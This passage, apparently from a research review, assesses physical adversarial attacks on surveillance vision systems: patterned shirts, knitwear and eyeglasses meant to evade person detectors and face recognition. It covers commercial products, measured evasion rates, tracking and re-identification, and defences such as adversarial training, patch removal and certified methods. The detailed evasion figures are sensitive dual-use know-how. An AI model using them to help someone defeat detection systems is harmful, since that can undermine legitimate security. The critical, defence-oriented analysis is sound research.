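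Real frames aren't independent, though, because two consecutive frames show almost the same pose, distance and light. If the pattern works in one, it will probably work in the next. Suppose the shirt hides people in 99% of frames when they walk straight towards the camera and in 15% when they walk past at an angle. If walks are split evenly between the two, the average is still 57%, but the chance of evading ten frames in a row is now about 45%, because about 90% of the head-on walks succeed.

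Zhou and colleagues' tests suggest how far the frames in a clip are from independent. Their stronger outfit hid the wearer in 86.2% of frames and throughout 39.6% of three-second clips. That is the clip rate expected from about six independent frames, although each clip had perhaps 90. Their weaker outfit, which hid the wearer in 56.6% of frames and throughout 2.1% of clips, gives about seven. A shirt that works in 57% of frames might therefore hide someone for a full three seconds about 2% of the time. This is a rough estimate from one team's footage, but it is much more realistic than treating all 90 frames as independent.

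The same dependence on distance works against the wearer over a longer walk. Someone in Xu and colleagues' shirt who approaches from 10 m away starts well outside the pattern's working range, so the detector can find them in many frames before they get close enough for the pattern to hide them. A high success rate measured at 2 m doesn't include any of those frames.

### Tracking, several cameras and re-identification

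Most video systems also link detections over time. A tracker predicts where each person will be in the next frame and matches the new detections to those predictions. It commonly ignores isolated detections, since many are false alarms, and keeps a track for a short time if the person is no longer detected.

A tracker that ignores isolated detections helps the wearer only briefly. Suppose it needs three detections in a row to start a track. If frames are independent, someone wearing the 57% shirt has a 63% chance of going ten frames without being tracked, compared with 0.4% if a single detection is enough. Over ten seconds, that 63% chance falls to less than one in a million. Once a track has started, hiding for a few frames doesn't help much, because the tracker continues the track across the gap.

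A face recognition system may search with only the clearest face from each track instead of every frame. This could help someone wearing patterned glasses, because the clearest frame also shows the pattern best, but it is bad for someone relying on blur and dark lenses.

404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes people-tracking cameras that can pan, tilt and zoom, including one mounted high above a traffic signal in Bakersfield, California. Zooming in would capture more of the pattern, but a view from above foreshortens a print on the chest, and most of the shirts and patches described earlier were tested from roughly chest height.

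A camera network can record the same target hundreds of times. According to a lawsuit cited in Bruce Schneier's *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (2025), 176 number-plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, recorded one driver 526 times between mid-February and early July. Those cameras record cars, but if a person passed cameras as often, with an independent 99% chance of evading them each time, the chance of evading them all 526 times would be about 0.5%.

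A camera network can also link sightings of a person without recognising their face. Person re-identification turns an image of the whole body into an embedding, as face recognition does with a face, and looks for similar embeddings from other cameras. Clothing is one of the strongest cues, so a bright adversarial shirt could make its wearer easier to follow once a camera detects them. Gait recognition uses the way someone walks, which neither glasses nor a printed chest panel changes. Both methods normally need a detector to find the person first. A pattern that always hides the wearer from the detector would therefore defeat them too, but one that works only most of the time may leave enough usable frames for either method.

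### Why hiding a body isn't the same as hiding a face

Companies and reporters often describe patterned clothes as protection from face recognition, even when the clothes were tested only against software that detects people. The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* connects the two on the reasoning that the software first finds the people in a scene and then runs a more demanding face-matching program on them, so it never tries to match anyone it missed in the first step.

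That is true of a system built this way, but many systems run a face detector directly on the whole picture. The recogniser then receives only the cropped face, so a pattern on the chest can't affect the match. Evidence about person detection therefore supports a claim about face recognition only if the system finds the whole person first, and a buyer has no easy way to check that.

### Simon Weckert's shirt

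Weckert's *Digital Camouflage* is a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes. It sells for $77, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*. Weckert trained the pattern with the open-source software behind the repeatable texture that Hu, Huang and colleagues published in 2022, and tested it against YOLO. In the video of the test, the detector labels every passer-by except the wearer as a person.

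Two reporters have seen the shirt work. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) held it up in front of a camera connected to a large screen, and the box around him disappeared until he moved the shirt away. This convincingly shows that the pattern affects that detector, but a shirt held up flat at close range is more like Thys and colleagues' board than a garment on a moving body. The reporter for Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* got the same result with a similar detector that runs in a web browser, apparently using Weckert's own footage, so this tested a second detector rather than the shirt under new conditions.

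Nobody has published a success rate for the shirt, and Weckert's page doesn't list which version of YOLO the tests used. The version matters because the older published patches hardly affected recent versions in Huang and colleagues' simulations.

Weckert is unusually careful not to overclaim. On the project's page, Weckert says that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that the shirt is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. The page makes no claim about defeating face recognition or any government system. Weckert's argument is political, that the public can't test the system at Kottbusser Tor, while a piece of fabric can defeat a widely used example of the same technology. The demonstrations support the claim about the fabric but, as Weckert acknowledges, they don't show how the Berlin system would react.

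### Bill Swearingen's patterns

Security researcher Bill Swearingen makes broader claims. Swearingen's project, noRecognition, searches for patterns that fool many models at once, and was the subject of a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 6, 2026. *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, a preview by Price, a member of the conference's review board, says the patterns cause failures in person detection, face detection and identity matching. It describes tests on YOLOv8, RetinaFace and ArcFace, "the same model architectures" that run inside products from Clearview AI, Axon and Palantir.

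Wu and colleagues' test on a retrained YOLOv2 showed that using the same architecture as the target helps an attacker somewhat. But a product with the same architecture may have different training data, image sizes and thresholds, and may add tracking, so a test on YOLOv8 doesn't establish whether an attack would work on an Axon body camera.

Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) ignores this difference. It reports that the patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms, "which means" that they can fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI, but that doesn't follow. It's also unclear whether any one pattern defeated all 11. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen claims to have beaten every model tested but is still looking for "that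 one pattern that works across many models at once". The same article reports 31.7 million tests, all of them digital.

The most specific results available come second-hand from hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur radio site's summary of Swearingen's research. It lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera, which makes it a better target than a generic model. In digital simulation, clothes patterned all over hid people from that detector in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. According to the summary, the project also compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size, as more academic teams should. But the summary gives no success rate for printed clothes and no figures for the face recognisers.

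The physical test that received the most attention used a car rather than clothing. TechSpot reports that, for the Def Con conference, Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Swearingen told reporters that they had "proved it was effective", with video to follow. Even if the video confirms this, hiding a rigid car from vehicle-detection software is little evidence that a patterned T-shirt would hide its wearer, and no evidence that it would defeat face recognition.

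Swearingen does seem to recognise the distinction. The notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* list "why person detection and facial recognition are different problems" among the topics of an interview. One of the products, a tube of fabric that can cover the neck and lower face, might affect face recognition directly. But a test would have to compare it with a plain tube, because covering the mouth and chin already hides part of the face.

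The crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, against a target of $5,000. Each garment is made in a run of 50, and each piece has a pattern generated for one person. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them, which is sensible but also stops other researchers from testing them. If a pattern fails, a shirt that nobody else owns would make its wearer easy to re-identify.

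### Knitwear and the claims made for it

The Italian brand Cap_able knits its patterns into jumpers, trousers and dresses. Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) says they "confuse facial recognition systems". However, Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that the company tests its clothes with YOLO, and that cameras can still recognise a wearer when only the face is in the picture. In The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, the founder, Rachele Didero, puts the success rate at about 60%, also measured with YOLO.

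So the claim about face recognition rests on the company's own tests of person detection. Even the 60% figure is hard to interpret without the distances, angles and confidence threshold, though it's close to what academic teams have measured for printed shirts under favourable conditions. At that rate, the detector would still detect the wearer in two frames out of five.

Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, a face recognition vendor, says its system still works on people wearing adversarial clothing. This is plausible for software that detects faces directly, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

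Some products don't depend on adversarial patterns. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* covers Cap_able and four other clothing brands, along with glasses from Reflectacles that block, absorb or reflect infrared light. The glasses could work against cameras that use infrared to map faces, without fooling a neural network. Blocking infrared would make little difference to an ordinary camera in daylight, which doesn't need it.

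This matters far more to a protester who believes an adversarial shirt works than to someone who buys one as a statement. *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, a 2020 study of how researchers had tested adversarial hats, clothing and glasses on people, came partly from this concern. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports that advocates had asked the study's researchers about using such techniques where failure could lead to prison. The researchers concluded that most of the attacks weren't ready for real use.

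Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that the current products are "mostly security theater" and points out that even a well-tested garment may stop working when the software changes. These patterns also don't stop a camera from recording, so an operator who keeps the footage can run a newer detector on it months later.

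## Defences and how well they hold

Operators can protect an existing detector by retraining it, erasing suspicious areas from the picture or adding a second kind of check. Most of these defences assume something about the pattern, usually that it is small. Researchers have tested many of them only against patterns computed without the defence in place. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and optimises against it, is much harder to stop.

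### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step, the software alters a training image x to raise the model's loss, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ: L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Here y is the correct label. In the standard version, δ may change every pixel, but only slightly, for example by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Glasses instead change a few pixels a lot.

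Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether standard defences stop adversarial glasses. They trained recognisers on photographs of ten people, then digitally added frames like those used in the 2016 attack, with patterns computed using full access to each defended model. The best adversarially trained recogniser identified under 40% of faces under strong attack. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was below 70%, compared with about 99% for an ordinary recogniser.

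Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image (1,000 in this test), classifies each one and returns the most common answer. Its accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak eyeglass attacks and often close to zero against strong ones.

Adversarial training worked against the type of attack it used. After a faint attack on the whole image, one adversarially trained recogniser still identified 83.83% of faces, compared with 1.70% for the ordinary one. The training failed against glasses mainly because it had prepared the model for a different attack.

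Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik therefore trained on rectangular occlusions instead. Their software slides a grey rectangle over each image to find where it disrupts recognition most, optimises the colours inside it, and trains the model on the result. The rectangles covered about 10% of the face image and could go anywhere on it. This made the recogniser far more robust to the glasses than either standard defence did, although the paper shows the result only as a chart. Glasses aren't rectangular, so the training shape doesn't seem to have to match the attack exactly.

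Size matters more. The same paper tested square patches on faces, with these accuracies:

| Training | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Standard adversarial training | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 28.85% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 33.80% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
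| Occlusions of 100 × 50 pixels | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% | 24.19% |
| Occlusions of 70 × 70 pixels | 99.41% | 98.37% | 97.29% | 96.53% | 63.23% | 44.14% |

Occlusion training worked well against patches somewhat larger than those used in training, but not against patches covering a quarter of the image. The two standard defences were worse than no defence against the smallest patches.

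Occlusion training also worked in a test on 40 pictures of stop signs with adversarial stickers. Against the longest attack, the classifier recognised 90.5% of the signs, compared with 25% without a defence, 42.5% with adversarial training and 62.5% with smoothing. But its accuracy on unaltered signs of all kinds fell from 98.69% to 92.51%. With a quicker way of placing the rectangles, accuracy on unaltered signs was 95.82%, and the classifier recognised 84% of the attacked signs.

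All of these attacks were digital. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik argue that attacks with real glasses would be weaker, since the pattern would also have to survive printing and changes of pose. Their argument is reasonable, but the recognisers chose between only ten people, so the results may not carry over to systems that compare embeddings.

### Finding and erasing the pattern

An operator who can't retrain the model can try to clean the picture first. Several defences look for areas that are unusually busy. They slide a window across the image and calculate its entropy:

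H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have brightness i. A blank wall has an entropy of 0, and a window divided equally between four brightness levels has an entropy of 2. A patch that looks like coloured static scores much higher. Jedi, one defence of this kind, maps the high-entropy areas, uses a small network to complete the outline of the patch, and fills the hole with plausible surroundings. IDBD combines entropy with a measure of how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, while LGS uses only the sharp differences and dampens them.

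Other defences are trained to recognise patches. SAC trains a network to outline a patch, completes the outline and removes everything inside it. NAPGuard trains a detector to draw boxes around patches. These methods depend on their training examples, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) warns that defences can be vulnerable to patches unlike those they were built for.

Other defences limit the signals inside the detector without altering the image. Patches tend to produce unusually strong features (the numbers a network calculates for each part of an image), so FNC caps the strength of features everywhere. APE first looks for areas with abnormal features and caps them only there.

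All of these defences assume that the pattern stands out from its surroundings. Those that erase the pattern also need enough of the person to remain visible afterwards. An adaptive attacker can make the pattern stand out less by smoothing it, which attackers already do to help the camera capture it. Learned detectors are no safer in principle. Sharif and colleagues' generated eyeglasses evaded a detector trained to spot attacks after the researchers optimised the eyeglasses against it.

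### One set of clothes against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested the defences named above and two others: a detector with standard adversarial training, and UDF, which adds a specially trained border around each picture.

To test the effect of patch size, the researchers first pasted square patches onto photographs of people, with sides 20% as long as the diagonal of the person's box. Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37.30 without a defence and over 53 with FNC. They then made the sides up to 50% longer, which more than doubles the area. At the largest size, a patch computed against FNC did as much damage as it would have without the defence, while one computed without knowledge of FNC still left the AP above 60. The optimiser had the same number of pattern pixels to adjust at every size, so larger patches were more effective because they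 covered more of the person.

A person can't comfortably carry a board that big, so the team turned to clothes. They optimised a pattern on a virtual person in a shirt and trousers, shifting it slightly at each step to allow for tailoring errors and differences in body shape. They did not try to make it look natural. They produced one outfit each against the undefended detector, adversarial training and FNC, and a fourth against all three at once.

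Two actors wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle 4 m from a camera. These are the attack success rates against Faster R-CNN:

| Defence | Outfit made against undefended detector | Against adversarial training | Against FNC | Combined outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
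| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

The combined outfit succeeded in at least 64.84% of images against every defence. (The abstract gives 96.06% for the undefended detector, but the table's 96.09% fits 123 of 128 frames, and the other figures also fit 128.)

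The rates with SAC and NAPGuard were identical to those with no defence, whichever outfit the actors wore. The simplest explanation is that neither defence detected the clothes as a patch. In simulation, when the virtual person wore a harmless random pattern, SAC lowered the detector's AP from 88.52 to 48.46, probably because it was erasing the clothing.

With adversarial training, only 5.47% of images fooled the model when the attacker had ignored the defence, but 76.56% did when the attacker knew about it. LGS and IDBD also helped a lot against attackers who ignored them. These defences might therefore help an operator facing people in copied or shop-bought patterns.

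The study used adaptive attacks, which are optimised against a specific defence, only for adversarial training and FNC. An attacker who optimised against the other seven defences could presumably do better still.

Large coverage causes different problems for different defences. A network that has learned to find small square patches may not recognise a whole outfit as a patch. A method that erases the outfit also removes most of the person, which helps the attacker. When the pattern covers the entire torso and legs, it influences nearly all the features the detector could use. Most defences did best when the wearer turned sideways, which reduced the visible pattern. From the front, the combined outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

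The result is strong evidence that defences built for patches don't protect against clothing, but the exact percentages are less certain. Both wearers were between 178 and 188 cm tall. The team required an overlap of 0.5, so a badly placed box counted as a success. The physical results also include no ordinary clothes for comparison. This matters most for adversarial training, which makes the detector worse at finding small, distant people. The team tested a second detector, FCOS, only in simulation, where clothes computed for the test reduced its AP to below 7 under every defence.

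### Guarantees against patches of limited size

Certified defences aim to prove that no patch below a given size can change a model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture with blank squares.

The defender first chooses the largest patch to guard against. The blank squares must be large enough, and close enough together, that at least one of them completely hides such a patch wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k squares along each side, the spacing s and the width m of each square are

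s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six squares per side, s is 33 and m is 64. The patch covers 2% of the image and each blank square covers about 8%.

The software classifies the picture once with each of the 36 squares in place. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each square whose answer differs from the majority and tries a second square in each position in turn. If the answer stays the same throughout, the software accepts it. If no minority answer passes this test, the software returns the majority answer.

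The guarantee applies to any picture that the classifier labels correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two squares. Suppose such a picture shows a dog, and an attacker adds a patch that makes the classifier answer "cat". One square hides the whole patch, so the answer with that square is still "dog", and the 36 answers can't all be "cat". When the software adds each second square to this view, the answer remains "dog", so the software accepts "dog".

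The attacker might also make another view produce "fox". If the square in that view doesn't hide the patch, one of the second squares will, and the answer will change to "dog", so the software rejects "fox". If "dog" was the majority answer from the start, the software rejects every wrong minority answer in the same way and returns "dog".

This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. It doesn't hold if the patch is bigger than the defender planned for, and it says nothing about pictures that fail the 666 tests. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. These are recent figures for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories:

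| Defence | Largest patch | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 1% of image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| PatchCURE | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT | 2% | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The PatchCleanser figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 84.8% accuracy for the same classifier without any defence. The guarantee against a 2% patch therefore lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.9 percentage points. The other rows come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and are for a different classifier. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser. VOT uses an older approach that classifies many small pieces of the picture and takes a vote, which loses much more accuracy.

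Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy for their own defence against a 2% patch. Their method uses one round of blank squares, placed so that exactly six hide any possible patch, and returns the label that appears exactly six times. The accuracy figure needs caution because their theorems cover the placement of the squares but not this voting rule. If an attacker let one more masked view produce the right label, that label's count would rise to seven, and the software would fall back on the majority answer, which the attacker might control.

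PatchCleanser's proof starts from a clean picture with a known label, so an operator can't use it to tell whether a new camera image is safe. *MRCert* adds more squares to certify a picture that may already contain a patch. In a test on 500 attacked ImageNet photographs, it certified the correct label for 35.1% of those that fooled the undefended classifier with a 16-pixel patch, and 24.8% with a 32-pixel one. PatchCURE certified none. However, MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 images of the standard test set, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

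It is easier to guarantee that a system will detect an attack than that it will answer correctly despite one. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy within 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points of ordinary accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and patches of similar size on two other datasets. But when the system detects an attack, it raises an alarm instead of giving an answer, and an attacker can trigger the alarm deliberately.

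PatchCleanser, which covers parts of an image with blank squares, works less well when the squares hide details needed to recognise the object. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German road signs and could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of them against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A square over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30 and 80 look the same. Training on pictures with the same blank squares raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The stronger model's accuracy on clean images was 99.2% without any defence and 93.7% with both retraining and PatchCleanser. In a test with actual patches, the defended model was 85.7% accurate, but the attacker didn't know about the defence.

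Glasses would probably cause a similar problem, because a single blank shape wide enough to hide the frames would also cover the eyes.

### Guarantees for people and other objects

Attacks that hide objects need a different defence because a detector has to find every object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. It runs the detector twice for each line, blanking out a different side each time, which adds 120 runs. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, one of those two runs excludes it. The software then combines the boxes from all the runs and removes duplicates. The operator doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape in advance, but calculating a guarantee requires both.

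On clean images, the method lowered AP by only 0.7 to 1.4 points across two detectors and two photo datasets. It guaranteed detection of 34.9% to 68.0% of objects when the patch covered 1% of the image and was well away from the object. When the patch could be on the object, as a worn pattern always is, this fell to between 11.7% and 22.5%. An object counted as detected if a correctly labelled box overlapped any part of it, so a box around only a person's foot would be enough.

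A person who appears 80 pixels wide and 200 tall in a 1,920 by 1,080 frame fills less than 1% of the picture, so a pattern covering the whole body would be within the 1% size limit but leave almost nothing clean to detect. *ObjectSeeker* excludes patches that cover the entire object, on the grounds that not even a human could find something completely hidden. A human can easily find a person in adversarial clothing, but the method has only an uncovered head or hand to work with.

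The extra runs take a lot of computation too, though the team estimates that the method can process 25 frames per second with eight graphics cards and other shortcuts. Operators could also use it on recorded footage, where speed matters less.

### Liveness checks for faces

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Some systems require the user to blink or turn their head. Others check for signs of a copy, such as the flatness of paper or the fine grid of a screen. Some phones project infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape. These checks are designed to stop people who hold up a photograph, play a video or wear a mask.

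Someone wearing adversarial glasses can blink and turn on request, and their face has the right depth, so they show all the usual signs of life. A liveness check may still detect printed paper on the frames, particularly if its training data included partial disguises. A lit phone over the mouth, like the one Leonenkova and colleagues used, seems more likely to fail, because liveness checks are also designed to detect screens.

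Asking the person to turn their head could also help if the system keeps checking identity during the turn, because adversarial frames usually work less well when the face isn't seen from the front. Matching faces by their shape would help more, because colours printed on a frame don't alter the nose or cheekbones. Infrared images alone are a weaker safeguard, because researchers have already adapted such glasses to near-infrared cameras.

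Liveness checks still need to be tested directly against adversarial glasses. The physical eyeglass experiments measured the recogniser's output, not whether the wearer would pass a liveness check, and they didn't involve an attacker optimising against both. A simpler defence at a staffed door is to ask people to take their glasses off. Neither this nor asking for a blink works with street cameras, because passers-by don't cooperate with them.

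### Checks over time, other sensors and human review

With video, a tracker can raise an alarm if someone disappears in the middle of a room, away from any door. This defence requires no assumption about the pattern's size, but the detector must find the wearer at least occasionally. An attacker can try to prevent that by optimising the pattern over a whole walk, as Zhou, Chan and colleagues did. They measured missed detections and didn't attack a tracking system, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well such an alarm would work.

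Another sensor can help if the pattern doesn't affect it. Printed ink doesn't change how far away the wearer is, so a depth camera or laser scanner should still register something the size of a person. The system has to act on that measurement even when the colour camera finds nobody. An attacker who prepares for both sensors may still evade them, as with the clothes that defeated visible and thermal detectors together.

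People are hard to fool with these patterns. A guard who looks at the video will see someone in a strange shirt, and an investigator comparing two faces can ignore the eyeglass frames. But organisations usually install detection software because nobody has time to watch every screen. If guards look only when the software draws a box, they won't see a person it misses.

One way around this is to have a guard check suspected attacks, but false alarms quickly become a burden. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence that Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues tested for comparison, raised alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean photographs. At those rates, a camera that checked one frame per second would produce 50 to 187 false alerts an hour. Many would come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike, but a guard responsible for 20 cameras would still soon learn to ignore them.

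## How feasibility is measured

The feasibility of an attack depends on how often it works, whether it still works from other angles and in other light, and whether people notice it. It also depends on what the attacker has to know, what the item costs, whether other people can wear it, and whether it still works after a software update. An attack that fools the software in 90% of test images can still be of little use if, for example, it requires the model's parameters or a guard would stop anyone dressed that way. Nearly every paper reports a success rate, but few measure the other factors carefully.

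### Effectiveness

Effectiveness is how much the pattern reduces the software's accuracy. Attack success rate (ASR) and average precision (AP) can both credit a pattern with mistakes that the software would have made anyway. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision*, a survey they revised in 2024, adjust for this by comparing accuracy with and without the attack:

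effectiveness = 1 − (accuracy with the attack / accuracy without it)

The measured effectiveness depends on what the person wears in the "without" condition. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports a test of clothes with pieces of insulating aerogel, in which the same volunteers stood in the same place in three outfits. Indoors, the detector YOLOv9 found them 19.89% of the time in the adversarial clothes, 73.47% in clothes with randomly placed aerogel and 92.88% in ordinary clothes. The effectiveness is therefore 1 − 19.89/92.88 = 0.79 compared with ordinary clothes and 0.73 compared with random aerogel.

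The higher figure measures what the wearer gains by changing clothes, and the lower one what the computed arrangement adds. Many papers report neither because they have no control outfit. Even with good controls, the success rate per image is not the chance of staying hidden for a whole walk, which is usually much lower.

### Robustness to view and light

Robustness is how much of the effect remains when the distance, angle, light or background changes. Researchers usually repeat the test under several conditions and report an average, which can hide conditions where the attack often fails. When Wang and colleagues tested the AdvCaT camouflage in simulation, it succeeded 77.0% of the time at a horizontal angle of 90 degrees but only 19.6% at 45 degrees. It averaged 49% across the six angles they tested. Someone walking past a camera passes through many angles, so the success rate at the worst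 angle matters a lot.

Each condition also needs its own control. In the same simulations, the success rate of Thys and colleagues' patch rose from 1.4% at 3 m to 28.1% at 9 m, but the patch probably wasn't hiding anyone. The detector also missed more people in random camouflage as the distance increased, and at both distances it missed them more often than people with the patch. Similarly, a newer patch called AdvReal succeeded 46.6% of the time at 90 degrees, compared with 49.3% for random camouflage.

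Tests that change one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when conditions are combined. A shirt might work at 6 m when the wearer faces the camera, and at close range when the wearer is turned 30 degrees, but fail when the wearer is both 6 m away and turned 30 degrees.

### Conspicuousness

Many researchers don't measure conspicuousness, and those who do usually ask people to rate pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 48 physical attacks in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The creators of 20 attacks described them as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 papers had no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it on people. The count is imperfect because the list in the paper's supplementary materials overlooks the 301-person survey of eyeglass frames.

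Li and colleagues then built a benchmark to compare attacks on one scale. It covers patterns on cars rather than clothing or glasses, but it is the most careful study of naturalness in this field. They used a driving simulator to make 2,688 images of cars, some with one of five kinds of adversarial pattern, some with harmless painted pictures and some unaltered, and varied the background, light, angle and distance.

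The 126 raters were recruited on a university campus and had an average age of 22. Each rater viewed 320 images for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and scored each image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) after viewing it.

Raters gave unaltered cars an average naturalness score of 3.93, while the most natural of the five attacks scored 2.77. Viewing conditions changed the ratings by up to 34.73%, and patterns looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. An attack called UPC looked more natural than one called AdvCam overall but less natural at 10 m, so a team could make its pattern look better than a rival's just by choosing the viewing distance. Raters also gave lower scores when their gaze stayed on the car, perhaps because a strange pattern holds people's attention.

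The raters didn't agree very well. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.22 at first and 0.34 after the team removed the most inconsistent ratings. The disagreement may be partly because raters were asked whether a picture was "natural and beautiful", even though a shirt can be ugly without looking suspicious.

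A follow-up with 28 people showed that how natural a picture looks depends on where it appears. When asked which pictures would look most natural on a car, participants preferred a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu. When they judged the pictures alone, they preferred a flower, a bird and the cat. A high rating for a flat picture of a dog, like the ratings Hu and colleagues collected for their patches, may therefore be a poor guide to how natural the same dog looks on someone's chest.

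Software can't yet replace the human raters. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the raters' scores. Its ranking of the simulated images had a correlation of 0.75 with the raters' ranking, but the correlation fell to 0.43 on photographs of a toy car with printed patterns stuck to it.

Judging a photograph also differs from seeing the wearer in person. Li and colleagues' raters, like the participants in the eyeglass survey, were looking for something odd, so their scores may overstate how many passers-by would notice. But a guard may see the wearer for much longer than 2.5 seconds and from several sides, and so may notice more than the raters did.

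Staff may also notice something odd without acting on it, as when a receptionist thinks a visitor's shirt is ugly but still lets them in. A better test would send people in patterned and ordinary clothes past staff who don't know about the experiment, record whether anyone stops them, and then ask the staff what they noticed. None of the clothing or eyewear experiments described earlier did this.

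### Knowledge, cost and manufacture

Papers usually describe the knowledge an attacker needs by calling the attack white-box or black-box, and sometimes by counting queries. These labels are too coarse for judging whether an attack is practical. An attacker can realistically carry out a white-box attack if the operator runs a model that anyone can download, but can't realistically query a street camera, which some black-box attacks require. Attackers may also need to know the camera's height, resolution and confidence threshold, which the labels don't cover.

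Cost figures tend to cover only materials. The $0.22 that Sharif and colleagues paid for each eyeglass print excludes the 3D-printed frames, the computing and the time spent photographing the wearer. Wang and colleagues optimised their camouflage for 800 rounds at about 71.5 seconds each, or roughly 16 hours of computing before any printing or sewing. Someone who has to try several designs would need to run the optimisation more than once.

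The best way to measure how hard an item is to make would be to give another team the published instructions and test what they produce. Niederhut's unsuccessful copy of the adversarial T-shirt came close to this, but he had to work from a screenshot.

### Other wearers and newer software

An attack is reusable if its pattern works for people whose bodies or faces weren't used to design it. The right measure is the success rate for each new wearer separately, because an average of 80% over five people could mean that a shirt works 80% of the time for everyone, or that it always works for four people and never for the fifth. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* gives only the average over its two actors, and many other papers also pool results across wearers.

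Persistence is whether a pattern still works after the operator updates the software. Researchers can estimate it by testing an old pattern on a newer model. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, clothes designed to fool YOLOv8 (2023) succeeded 63.2% of the time against YOLO26 (2026). But Huang and colleagues tested patches from 2019 to 2021 and found that they had almost no effect on newer detectors. The difference may come from the size of the patterned area, the age of the patterns or the choice of detectors, so neither result shows how long patterns last in general.

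Replacing one public model with another also imitates a real update only roughly. An operator might keep the same architecture but add photographs of the adversarial shirt to the training data, change the threshold or install a sharper camera. The wearer normally wouldn't know about these changes.

### How surveys score the carriers

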